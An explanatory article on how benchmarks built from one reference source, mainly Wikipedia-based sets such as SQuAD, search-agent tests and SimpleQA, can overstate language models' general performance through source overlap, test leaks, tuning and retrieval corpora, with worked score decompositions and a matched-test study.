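# How Benchmark Questions Drawn from One Reference Source Can Overstate a Model's General Performance

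## What a score on a single-source benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with reference answers and a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to measure language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many benchmarks take their questions from one body of text. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes a well-known example, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. The researchers paid online workers to write its questions about paragraphs from English Wikipedia. One question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" The source paragraph describes precipitation as condensed water vapor that "falls under gravity", and the reference answer is "gravity".

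A single-source benchmark is one whose questions or answers come wholly or mostly from one body of text, called its *source*. The source of SQuAD, for example, is Wikipedia. People who read a high score on such a test usually want to know how well the model would do more broadly, such as on questions about newspapers, company records or medical notes. How well the score predicts this depends on how the model got its answers.

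### Three ways to reach "gravity"

In the original SQuAD test, the system receives the paragraph containing the answer along with the question and only has to pick out the right words. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, compare two other kinds of test to exams. In an open-book test, the system can look things up but has to find the relevant text itself. A closed-book score is what a model gets when it has no documents or search, like a student answering from memory.

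A model could answer "gravity" without seeing the paragraph, because many schoolbooks teach it. Another question on the same paragraph asks for a main form of precipitation besides drizzle, rain, snow, sleet and hail. The reference answer is "graupel", so "freezing rain" would be marked wrong even though it is also a reasonable answer. A model that answers "graupel" without seeing the paragraph may know meteorology, or it may have learned the paragraph's list during training.

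The open-book version now usually takes the form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The collection it can search is its retrieval corpus. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, using a single copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, split into 21 million 100-word passages, as the corpus. One component turned the question into a list of numbers and found the passages whose lists were closest to it. A second component estimated the probability of each answer given each passage, and the system added up these probabilities, giving more weight to the passages that matched the question best. A corpus like that very probably contains some version of the precipitation paragraph. The document that contains the answer, often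 the one somebody used to write the question, is called the *gold document*.

A model that fetches passages can still answer from memory. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries paired with Wikipedia pages, Lewis and colleagues' model answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no fetched passage contained the answer.

Such tests commonly report two scores. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers that match a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. If *p* is the share of the system's words that appear in the reference answer, and *r* is the share of the reference answer's words that the system produced, then F1 = 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*). If the reference answer is "gravity" and the system answers "under gravity", then *p* = 1/2 and *r* = 1, so the answer earns an F1 of 0.67 and an exact match of zero. Strict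 scoring can therefore lower a score even as other factors raise it. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 150 answers to Natural Questions that the automatic scoring had rejected. They found 20 that were correct but worded differently from the reference, 20 that were correct but missing from the reference list, and 17 to questions that nobody could answer without the original context.

A model's score on the same questions can vary by about 55 points depending on whether it answers from memory, from a passage in its training data, or from the original source paragraph. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) measured this with nanochat, a family of small models whose entire training text is public. A search of that text, a collection of almost 100 million educational web documents, found answers to 70.9% of the 10,570 questions in SQuAD's validation set. On those questions, the best model, with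 2.2 billion parameters, had an exact match of 16.7% from memory alone. It reached 51.2% when given about 200 words from a training document that contained the answer, and 72.1% when given the original Wikipedia paragraph. The model didn't have to search for the training passage, so the 51.2% doesn't include search failures.

Memory helps even in the reading test. With the original paragraph supplied, the same model scored 72.1% on questions whose answers were in its training text and 61.0% on the rest. Some of that gap probably reflects differences between the questions, since a fact that the search could not find in so large a collection is likely to be unusual. The evidence on closed-book scores is less ambiguous. In the 2026 paper *Knowledgeless Language Models*, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 33.4% on closed-book SQuAD after ordinary training and 1.8% after training on anonymized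 text.

### Why authors build from one source

Wikipedia's license lets anyone copy and redistribute the text, so authors can publish the passages together with the questions. Licensing still shapes new benchmarks. *OenoBench* (Khudov, 2026) contains 3,266 questions about wine and uses only sources whose terms permit scraping and redistribution. Government registers supplied about a fifth of the underlying facts, and most of the rest came from Wikipedia, its sister database Wikidata, the websites of wine bodies, and journals.

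Answers copied from a known text are also easier for a program to grade than free prose, which is partly why Rajpurkar and colleagues required every SQuAD answer to be a run of words from the paragraph. Collecting the questions was cheap too. Workers earned $9 an hour and had about four minutes to write up to five questions on a paragraph, or 60 cents a paragraph and at least 12 cents a question. At that rate, the questions for all 23,215 paragraphs would have cost roughly $14,000 in wages, not counting the extra answers collected for the test portions.

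In *KILT*, Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020) tied eleven existing datasets to one Wikipedia snapshot of 5.9 million articles, so that a research group would need to index only one collection. They looked in the snapshot for the evidence behind each item and removed development and test items that had no close match. For all but one type of task, this removed an average of 18% of those items. Every remaining item has its evidence in the snapshot. This is sensible for comparing systems with one another, but a KILT score doesn't show how a system behaves when its corpus lacks the answer.

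### Four routes to an overstated score

A score is too high only in relation to some claim. Under the definition in *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026), earlier access to the material counts as contamination when it lets a system reach the score by some means other than the claimed capability. A closed-book score on Wikipedia questions directly supports the claim that a model remembers a good deal of Wikipedia, but it can mislead in four ways as evidence that the model answers factual questions well.

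Developers can tune a system to the source's style and topics without using any test questions. SQuAD's articles come from the 10,000 most prominent pages of English Wikipedia. About a third of its answers are names and another fifth are dates or numbers, so a model trained on thousands of its question-answer pairs learns roughly what form an answer is likely to take. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this kind of tuning "benchmaxxing", and its evidence on current models comes from programming. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a recent Chinese model, solved 83.8% of 89 familiar coding tasks but only 68.0% after the requirements or starting code were changed. The altered tasks may also be somewhat harder, so tuning may not account for the entire 15.8-point drop.

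Training data can also inflate a benchmark score. *Source overlap* means that the training data or retrieval corpus contains the text behind a question, such as the Wikipedia paragraph behind the precipitation question, but not the question and answer as a pair. A *test leak* means that the training data or corpus contains the benchmark question itself, with or without its answer. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a study that searched very large text collections for benchmark items, found leaked questions with the original answer, with a reworded answer, and with no answer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, had already warned that text scraped from the web can include test content because people post it there.

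The usual remedy for a leak is a private test set, but this does not prevent source overlap. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genomics benchmark written from published case reports. Nobody outside has seen the questions, but the reports are in ordinary web crawls, so the benchmark is compromised from the start, at least as a test of anything beyond recall.

Leaks and overlap also vary in how much they affect a score. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists a verbatim item, a paraphrase and a source document without the question as cases that inflate scores by different mechanisms and to different degrees. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, report work in which overlap between training and test data did not improve performance at all. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a recent model from the Chinese company Baidu, is at the other extreme.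 *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes how it wrote out whole test questions with their answers, none of which were in its input. Its average over 20 benchmark entries falls from 85.17 to 68.55 if every item it recited is counted as wrong. That correction is harsh because the model might have solved some of those items unaided, but it also misses any items the model had seen and did not recite.

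A RAG system's benchmark score may overstate its general performance if its retrieval corpus contains the gold document, from which the question was written. In the nanochat experiment, the model scored 21 points higher with the original paragraph than with another passage that also contained the answer. Gu and colleagues compare the original paragraph to an answer booklet and the other passage to a textbook. A user whose questions come from elsewhere may have neither. When a slightly smaller nanochat model was given only an irrelevant passage, its exact match on SQuAD was 9.1%, compared with 12.2% with no passage. Scores may also be inflated for medical systems that search PubMed, the index of biomedical papers, while answering questions written from PubMed abstracts. An agent with live web search can search the open web, which includes the benchmark questions themselves.

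Shared documents also make a score look more certain than it should, without changing the score itself. SQuAD's 10,570 development questions come from 48 articles. A model that struggles with one article will tend to miss several of its questions, so the set carries less information than 10,570 unrelated questions would. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated the standard error for DROP, a similar reading test. Standard error measures how far a score would typically move with a fresh draw of questions. It was 0.44 points when all questions were treated as independent and 1.34 points after allowing for shared passages. A two-point lead between two models that looks decisive with the smaller figure can be well within the range of chance with the larger one.

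### Splitting the gap between two scores

Suppose a system does well on a Wikipedia test and worse on a newspaper test. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues worked out a way to divide such a difference into parts when they rebuilt two image-recognition benchmarks (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Miller, Krauth and colleagues later applied it to new SQuAD tests from Wikipedia and three other sources (*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, 2020).

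Let *S* be the original test and *D* the whole population of questions that its recipe could have produced, of which *S* is one sample. Let *S′* and *D′* be the same for the new test. Writing *A* for the system's score (the two papers use error instead, which flips the signs), the gap is

*A(S)* − *A(S′)* = [*A(S)* − *A(D)*] + [*A(D)* − *A(D′)*] + [*A(D′)* − *A(S′)*]

The first bracket is the *adaptivity gap*, which is how much better the system does on the old test's questions than on others of the same kind because its developers fitted it to that test. This gap also includes luck in the original draw. The second is the *distribution gap*, the change in score from moving to a different population of questions. A difference in population between the data used to build a system and the test data is called a *distribution shift*. The last bracket is the *sampling gap*, the effect of chance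 in which questions were selected for the new test, which both papers call the generalization gap.

Suppose a system scores 85 on the Wikipedia test and 74 on the newspaper test, a difference of 11 points. If it would score 83 on all possible Wikipedia questions of that kind and 75 on all possible newspaper questions, the adaptivity gap is 2 points (85 − 83), the distribution gap is 8 (83 − 75) and the sampling gap is 1 (75 − 74).

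In practice nobody sees the 83 or the 75, so the division takes further evidence. One approach is to write a new test from the same source. Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, using the same photo site, a similar period and the same labeling instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points. With 10,000 new images, sampling luck could account for about one point. Overfitting to the old test was also an unlikely cause, because the later models had the most chances to adapt to it but lost the least. When the researchers kept only the easiest new images, accuracy returned almost exactly to the old scores. They attributed the drop to slightly harder images, a distribution gap that arose without a change of source. A similar gap probably explains some of the difference between scores on a Wikipedia test and a newspaper test, so the whole difference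 should not be attributed to the source.

Of the four routes, only a test leak belongs to the adaptivity gap, because it helps only on the leaked questions. A fresh set of Wikipedia questions would expose it. Source overlap, tuning to Wikipedia's style and a Wikipedia retrieval corpus also help on fresh Wikipedia questions, so they contribute to the distribution gap, and only questions from another source will reveal them. Because questions share documents, the sampling error is larger than the usual formula suggests.

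### A score can be too high while the gain is real

A question is *in-source* if it comes from the source a system trained on or can search, and *out-of-source* if it comes from anywhere else. The common labels "in-domain" and "out-of-domain" are looser. They describe how closely a test set resembles the training data, so an out-of-domain set may still come from the same source as that data. An overstated *level* is an in-source score that is higher than the system would get on out-of-source questions. An overstated *gain* is an in-source improvement that does not carry over to out-of-source questions. Evidence of one is not evidence of the other, though people often treat it that way.

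Suppose a new system scores 86 on a Wikipedia test and its predecessor scored 80. On a test built the same way and equally difficult, but drawn from newspapers, they score 76 and 70. The Wikipedia test overstated both scores by ten points but measured the six-point gain correctly. If the newspaper scores had been 71 and 70, five of the six points would have been specific to Wikipedia.

The ImageNet results look like the first case. Across their models, Recht and colleagues fitted the relation new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2. A model that scores 80% on the old test would therefore score about 68.6% on the new one, and a model that scores 82% would score about 70.8%. The old scores overstate both models' accuracy on the new test by more than 11 points but rank the two correctly. Miller and colleagues found much the same on SQuAD.

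Comparing two systems by the difference between their scores works when both have the same advantage, because the advantage cancels out. It fails when only one has it, for example because only one system searches Wikipedia or only one developer's training crawl included the test questions. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had the highest average of the four models, more than five points ahead of the next, but the lowest once recited items were given no credit.

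## Tracing where the questions, training data and search corpus come from

A reader can often tell from published papers, without running any model, whether a system has an advantage on a test and whether a rival shares it. One way to check is to make a provenance table with one row per test set, recording who wrote the questions, what text they used, where the answers are, what the system trained on and what it can search. If the answers are in Wikipedia and the system trained on Wikipedia or can search it, the score may depend on that overlap.

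### Where to look

A test set is best documented in the paper that introduced it, usually in a section on data collection. Later papers shorten these descriptions and sometimes change them. For example, *Model What Matters* (2026), a paper on search agents (models that run their own searches while answering), describes the test set PopQA as 14,267 questions about "popular culture entities". *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which introduced PopQA, describes questions about facts such as a person's occupation or a book's author, with subjects ranging from famous to obscure.

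When a test set lists a reference web page for every question, counting the domains in that list is more reliable than any description of the set. Other sets combine questions from older datasets, which the table should also name in case the system trained on one of them. Machine-written questions have a source too; *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) notes that the pipeline behind the synthetic dataset ASearcher draws largely on Wikipedia.

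Identifying the search corpus only as "Wikipedia" is too vague. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *SimpleWikiSearch*, criticize many papers on search agents for not saying which copy of Wikipedia the agent searched or how the researchers cleaned and divided the pages. The most common corpus comes from the December 20, 2018 copy, which Lewis and colleagues used. Its makers removed tables, lists and infoboxes (the fact panels beside articles), so a fact that appears only in an infobox is missing from this corpus. The KILT snapshot, from August 2019, yields about 1.2 million more passages when cut into the same 100-word pieces. Xiong and Zhang's corpus dates from June 2026 and keeps the tables.

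The training entry has two parts. Papers usually name the question sets used for fine-tuning, the last stage of training, but they can seldom describe the much larger body of text used to train the base model, because many developers keep that text private.

A missing record should be entered as "unknown", which cannot support a claim that a test is out-of-source. A public corpus file can partly substitute for the record, even if the paper describes the corpus poorly. For example, *GrepSeek* (Salemi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) links to the 14-gigabyte file that its agent searched, so anyone can check whether it contains a particular article.

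When a model's training text is private, a closed-book test, in which the model answers without documents, gives some indication of what that text contained. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model correctly answered 40.8% of the questions in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and 3.1% of those in MuSiQue, whose questions chain several facts together. The TriviaQA result shows that the model had learned many of the answers, but not where it learned them. The text needed for MuSiQue may also have been in the training data despite the low score, since a model can know each fact and still fail to combine them.

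*When Not to Trust Language Models* used another stand-in, the monthly views of the Wikipedia page about a question's subject. The largest GPT-3 model tended to do better on subjects with more views, and it correctly answered only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects. The model is old, but page views are still an easy way to guess which questions a model could answer from memory.

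### The usual tests for search agents

Jin and colleagues trained models to decide when to search. The model writes a query, reads the three passages that come back, and either searches again or answers. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and a reward strengthens the behavior that led to success. The reward depended only on whether the final answer exactly matched the reference answer.

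The researchers trained the model on the combined training questions of Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and it could search only the 2018 Wikipedia corpus. They tested it on seven sets, labeling Natural Questions and HotpotQA in-domain and the other five out-of-domain. The setup is still in use. Salemi and colleagues trained on the same pair, searched the same corpus and used the same seven tests. *Model What Matters*, from October 2026, also uses the seven tests with a 2018 Wikipedia corpus.

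| Test set and label | Who wrote the questions | From what text | Where the answers are | Trained on | Can search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (in-domain) | Google users | None; they are real searches | Wikipedia | Natural Questions, HotpotQA | 2018 Wikipedia |
| HotpotQA (in-domain) | Paid online workers | Pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs | The same paragraphs | Natural Questions, HotpotQA | 2018 Wikipedia |
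| TriviaQA (out-of-domain) | Trivia enthusiasts | Quiz websites | Wikipedia and other web pages | Natural Questions, HotpotQA | 2018 Wikipedia |
| PopQA (out-of-domain) | A program filling in templates | Wikidata | Wikidata; mostly also Wikipedia | Natural Questions, HotpotQA | 2018 Wikipedia |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (out-of-domain) | A program using templates and rules | Wikidata and Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Natural Questions, HotpotQA | 2018 Wikipedia |
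| MuSiQue (out-of-domain) | Researchers joining existing questions | Five Wikipedia-based datasets | Wikipedia | Natural Questions, HotpotQA | 2018 Wikipedia |
| Bamboogle (out-of-domain) | People, by hand | Unknown | Wikipedia | Natural Questions, HotpotQA | 2018 Wikipedia |

Natural Questions uses Wikipedia as evidence for Google queries, as *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) notes, whereas HotpotQA's questions were written from Wikipedia. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) followed links between the opening paragraphs of articles, showed workers two connected paragraphs and asked them to write a question that needed both. One question asks for the earlier band of a Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album "Apple" appeared. A paragraph about Mother Love Bone identifies him as Andrew Wood, and a paragraph about another album links him to the earlier band, Malfunkshun.

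TriviaQA is arguably the clearest exception, because nobody wrote its questions while looking at the evidence. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected the questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league sites, and only afterward looked for evidence in Bing search results and in Wikipedia articles on the things each question mentioned. Even so, about 93% of the answers in a sample of 200 were titles of Wikipedia articles. Those articles don't necessarily answer the questions, but their existence makes Wikipedia a good place to look.

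The PopQA team took 16 kinds of facts from Wikidata and put each subject into a hand-written question template, with the accepted answers also coming from Wikidata. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, which was built using ordinary text along with templates and logical rules applied to Wikidata. One rule turns "father of the father" into "paternal grandfather", so the question never mentions the person in between.

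*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) joined single-fact questions into chains of two to four steps. *ConRAG* (2026) gives the example "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" and traces the single-fact questions to five datasets, all built on Wikipedia. Bamboogle has only 125 questions. According to *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, its makers chose questions that a popular search engine could not answer directly, but for which both pieces of evidence needed are in Wikipedia.

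### What "out-of-domain" means here

The label describes a real difference, because a system trained on Google searches and workers' questions about linked paragraphs is then tested on quiz clues, questions built from templates, and questions that need longer chains of reasoning. Jin and colleagues' results show that this can expose a weakness. They also fine-tuned a model on example answers from the same two training sets and compared it with the 7-billion-parameter model answering directly. Fine-tuning raised the in-domain score on Natural Questions from 13.4% to 31.8%, but lowered the out-of-domain scores on TriviaQA from 40.8% to 35.4% and on PopQA from 14.0% to 12.1%.

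The best 7-billion-parameter version of the search-trained model beat ordinary RAG by an average of about 13 points on the two in-domain sets and 12.5 points on the five out-of-domain sets. The largest gain was 22 points on Bamboogle, a small set in which each question is worth 0.8 points. The average gain on the other four out-of-domain sets was 10 points. These gains are good evidence that the training carried over to new kinds of question.

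It is much weaker evidence about new kinds of text. Agents searched the same copy of Wikipedia in all seven tests, so an agent that had learned how Wikipedia titles its articles, or how much an opening paragraph usually covers, could use that on every test. This includes TriviaQA. Its questions and reference answers came from quiz sites, but under this protocol an agent that doesn't remember the answer can consult only Wikipedia. These tests do not measure whether Wikipedia-trained agents do as well on the open web.

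Whether a dataset is labelled in-domain also depends on the training set. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes an agent trained on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which makes 2WikiMultiHopQA in-domain and Natural Questions out-of-domain, the reverse of Jin and colleagues' labels. The same paper describes all seven datasets as "built over Wikipedia-style encyclopedic knowledge". This is too broad for TriviaQA's questions, but it correctly indicates that an "out-of-domain" dataset can still share a source with the training data.

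Salemi and colleagues added an eighth test, BrowseComp-Plus, which breaks the pattern in the last column because it comes with its own corpus. All their systems scored lower on it than on most of the other tests. But it is also harder, with up to 16 rounds of search instead of six, so the lower scores don't isolate the effect of changing the corpus.

### SimpleQA and its reference pages

OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, includes links to pages supporting its answers, which can help trace where the questions come from. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how human contractors wrote the questions and linked to a page supporting each answer. A second contractor answered each question independently and supplied one to three further links. The team kept a question only if the two answers agreed and the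 links included at least two domains.

Wikipedia was one of the sources for about 3,500 questions, or 81%. Fandom.com, which hosts fan-written wikis, was second with 410. Because of the two-domain rule, no question relies on Wikipedia alone. The counts don't separate questions that a contractor wrote from a Wikipedia article from those that someone only checked there, so "Wikipedia among the sources for 81%" is accurate in the table, but "written from Wikipedia" would be an overstatement. Wikipedia may also contain answers to the remaining 800 or so questions, though neither contractor cited it.

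*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a Google project, reports a lot of repetition in SimpleQA. For example, 119 questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. The researchers first kept only one question per reference page, which cut the set from 4,326 questions to 3,095. Further filtering and correction reduced it to 1,000.

The one-per-page rule makes the questions less alike, which also matters for error bars. It does little to reduce dependence on Wikipedia, because every Wikipedia article has its own address, so forty questions from forty articles all stay. Haas and colleagues found a "strong prevalence of established encyclopedias" among the domains in the finished set. They took this as a sign of credible sources, and it does support the accuracy of the answers, but it also limits what the set can show about how a model handles facts that encyclopedias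 leave out.

Another filter may have increased the dependence on Wikipedia. Haas and colleagues removed 809 questions because a reference page belonged to a publisher that restricts how AI companies use its site. Wikipedia was almost certainly not one of those publishers, because the filter would then have removed most of the set. The remaining questions probably rely more on pages that developers are free to collect for training.

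The choice of which question to keep also affects comparisons between models. Where several questions shared a page, the researchers preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly, and they used the same test of difficulty in later steps. Suppose two models each answer half the questions correctly, but not the same half. Keeping mainly the questions that one model missed sharply lowers that model's score and may barely change the other's.

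The published scores partly fit this pattern. They combine the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. (This measure is also called F1, but it doesn't involve word overlap.) Between the original set and the new one, GPT-4o fell from 38.4 to 34.9, while DeepSeek R1, which played no part in the filtering, rose from 31.9 to 33.3, so GPT-4o's lead shrank from 6.5 points to 1.6. Claude Opus 4, a successor to one of the three filter models, went from slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 to five points behind. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also a successor to a filter model, lost only 1.4 points, which could be chance. Haas and colleagues also corrected answers and rebalanced topics, so the filter may not explain all of these changes.

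The original SimpleQA had a similar bias, because contractors could keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. The effect is probably smaller for current models, whose mistakes have less in common with GPT-4o's. A provenance table should name any models used to select questions in this way.

SimpleQA Verified is meant to measure what a model remembers, but Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores when models can use tools such as web search. A score obtained with search is therefore very weak evidence of how much a model remembers.

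### When the corpus lacks the evidence

For the seven search-agent tests, even a good search often can't find the answers, although the table lists Wikipedia as both their source and the search corpus. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) searched the 2018 corpus for every supporting document listed for the training and validation questions of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and found that 295,331 were missing. Of the 9,000 questions they had sampled from the three sets for training, 3,321 lacked their supporting evidence in the corpus.

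These gaps can affect what the model learns in training. The four reinforcement learning methods in the study all have the model attempt each question eight times and learn from the difference between its better and worse attempts, so it learns nothing from a question if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. With Jin and colleagues' method, the model answered 1,697 of the 3,321 questions correctly at least once, presumably in most cases from memory or by guessing. It got 831 of them right every time and the other 866, nearly a tenth of the training set, right only some of the time. On those 866 questions, training strengthened whatever searches happened to precede a correct answer.

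Zhao and colleagues then added the missing documents and retrained the four methods, each starting from Qwen3-8B. The scores below are exact-match percentages averaged over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue, Bamboogle and PopQA.

| Training method | Trained and tested on the 2018 corpus | Trained on the 2018 corpus, tested on the repaired one | Trained and tested on the repaired corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
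| Search-R1 | 36.2 | 43.7 | 49.5 |
| GiGPO | 36.9 | 44.1 | 47.2 |
| IGPO | 36.4 | 43.7 | 49.1 |
| Tree-GRPO | 35.8 | 42.6 | 44.6 |

Training on the repaired corpus raised scores by 2 to 6 points when the test corpus stayed the same. Changing only the test corpus had a larger effect, about 7 to 10 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that how complete the corpus is matters more than the training algorithm. The best and worst algorithms are 4.9 points apart on the repaired corpus. The training corpus had a larger effect than this gap for two of the four methods, and the test corpus did for all four.

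Search-R1 also moved from third to first among the four methods when the researchers trained and tested on the repaired corpus instead of the 2018 one. The methods were only 1.1 points apart on the 2018 corpus, so their ranking there meant little. Beating Search-R1 by a point on that corpus is therefore weak evidence that a new algorithm is better.

To check that the missing documents caused the difference, Zhao and colleagues removed the unanswerable questions from training and compared the two corpora again. The difference shrank to about one point or less, and two of the four methods did slightly better with the 2018 corpus.

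The averages combine benchmarks that were affected very differently. The Search-R1 model trained on the repaired corpus scored 70.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA when it searched that corpus and 46.0% when it searched only the 2018 one. With the 2018 corpus, its score fell by about 7 points on HotpotQA and by under 3 on PopQA, but rose by 2 on Bamboogle. A low published score on 2WikiMultiHopQA may therefore be due more to the corpus than to the agent.

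This check is easy for datasets that list their supporting documents. It is harder for TriviaQA because Joshi and colleagues chose its evidence automatically, by looking for pages that contained the answer. In a sample they examined, the Wikipedia evidence answered the question about 80% of the time. Searching a corpus for the answer string will therefore overstate how many questions the corpus can answer.

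Repairing a corpus also changes what a test measures. Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents for validation questions as well as training questions, so scores on these three datasets, like KILT scores, no longer measure how well an agent performs when its corpus lacks the answer.

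## Building a matched test from a different source

A provenance table can show that a system and a test share a source, but not how many points the shared source adds to the system's score. Measuring that requires a second test, built the same way and equally difficult, with only the source changed. If the writers, question style or passage length also change, any of them could cause a lower score.

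The most complete example is still a 2020 study in which Miller and colleagues built four new test sets for SQuAD, one from new Wikipedia articles and the others from New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. They ran more than 100 question-answering systems on these sets. The study's design is still current, although those systems are long out of date.

### Keeping everything but the text the same

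The researchers got the original code from SQuAD's makers and repeated each step. For the Wikipedia set, they drew 48 articles at random from the same list of 10,000 pages, leaving out any already used for SQuAD's training or development questions. They took the text as it stood around SQuAD's release in June 2016, so that later changes to Wikipedia would not matter. The newspaper articles date from 2015 and the Reddit posts from January 2016. The Amazon reviews are all of home and kitchen products.

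Newspaper paragraphs are much shorter than Wikipedia's, so the team joined some of them to the paragraph that followed. They also combined each Reddit post's title with its body. They then selected passages from every source so that the distribution of lengths in characters exactly matched SQuAD's. Longer passages contain more possible wrong answers, so without this step a lower score might be due to passage length.

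Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the questions. They had the same instructions, screen layout, qualifications and time limits as the original workers, and were paid $9.60 an hour, the original $9 adjusted for inflation. For each paragraph, one worker wrote up to five questions, and at least two others answered each question. The process differed from the original in two ways: the original team had reached its workers through a platform that no longer existed, and the new workers each handled at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article.

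A matched test needs a human baseline because closely following the original procedure can still produce harder questions, as Recht and colleagues found with ImageNet. Three of the researchers who built the new SQuAD test sets practiced on 500 SQuAD training questions, checking their answers against the reference answers. They then answered about 1,000 questions from the original development set and about as many from each new set. The practice was important because paid workers don't know how much detail a SQuAD answer should include, which lowers their scores for reasons unrelated to reading. The researchers averaged an F1 of 95.1 on the original questions, matching the best system.

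If people's scores fall as much as the systems' scores do on the new questions, those questions are probably harder or more carelessly written. If only the systems' scores fall, the systems have a weakness that people don't share.

### A fresh Wikipedia test as the control

The new Wikipedia set comes from the same source as the original, so it measures how much scores change when researchers only repeat the procedure for building the test. The scores changed little. F1 differed between the old and new Wikipedia tests by an average of 1.5 points, and by at most 2.7 points for 95% of the systems.

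Miller and colleagues plotted systems' scores on the new questions against their scores on the old SQuAD questions and found a straight line that accounted for 99% of the variation. This is evidence against overfitting to the old test, which was a reasonable suspicion because developers had competed on the SQuAD leaderboard for almost four years. If the leading systems had adapted to the old questions, their scores on the new ones would have leveled off while their old scores kept rising.

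The line had a slope of 0.92, so the stronger systems tended to lose slightly more. The top system, a 2019 language model called XLNet, fell from 95.1 to 92.3. The human average fell by nearly the same amount, from 95.1 to 92.4, even though the people had not practiced on the old test for years, so XLNet's drop may not be a sign of overfitting. Flawed questions may explain part of the fall. When the researchers removed malformed questions and answers from the new set by hand, the systems' scores rose by an average of 0.86 points, although the same cleaning might also have raised scores on the original set.

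A related comparison suggests that a leak would have been visible. The researchers plotted scores on SQuAD's public development questions against scores on its hidden test, and only three systems, all trained on the development questions, were clearly off the line.

### Newspapers, forum posts and product reviews

Because the adaptivity gap is almost zero, any much larger drop on the other sets must come from the change of text. The table gives the drops in F1 relative to the original SQuAD, along with the slope of the best-fit line relating the systems' new scores to their old ones.

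| New test set | Documents | Questions | Average fall, systems | Average fall, people | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 48 | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| New York Times | 797 | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 1,969 | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 1,909 | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

The New York Times set, like the other two, comes from outside Wikipedia, but the systems' scores fell only a few points on it. A single non-Wikipedia test is therefore a poor guide to how a system will do outside Wikipedia in general. The drop may have been small because newspaper prose, like most encyclopedia prose, is edited, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

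People found the Reddit and Amazon questions hardly more difficult than fresh Wikipedia questions, on which their scores fell 2.7 points. The newspaper questions may even have been easier. The samples are small, and each person's score has a margin of error of a little over a point, but errors of that size can't account for drops of 14 and 17 points in the systems' scores.

The averages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because they compare people who started at 95 with systems that mostly started much lower, and the weaker systems fell furthest. A fairer comparison uses XLNet-123, a variant of XLNet that scored 94.9 on SQuAD and 85.7 on Amazon reviews, a drop of 9.2 points. People fell 3.0 points, from 95.1 to 92.1. For a system of that strength, the change of source lowered the score by about six points beyond the drop that the change in difficulty caused for people, well below what the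 17.4-point average suggests.

On the newspaper set, XLNet lost nearly 10 points of F1 and 40 points of exact match, whereas BERT, Google's 2018 language model, lost only about 2 points of F1. The much larger drop in exact match means that many of XLNet's answers still shared words with the reference answers but no longer matched them exactly. That looks more like a problem with where the answers began and ended than a failure to understand newspapers. Standardizing the characters and punctuation didn't fix the problem, and XLNet-123 didn't have it. Anyone running a matched test should look at both scores and read some of the wrong answers before concluding that a system can't handle the new source.

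### Lower scores, but larger gains

A slope of 1.36 means that, across these systems, each additional point on SQuAD went with about 1.36 additional points on Amazon reviews. The SQuAD scores greatly overstated how well the systems would read reviews, but the improvements from one system to another carried over to the reviews and were larger there.

| | SQuAD F1 | Amazon F1 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
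| People | 95.1 | 92.1 | 3.0 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 13.4 |
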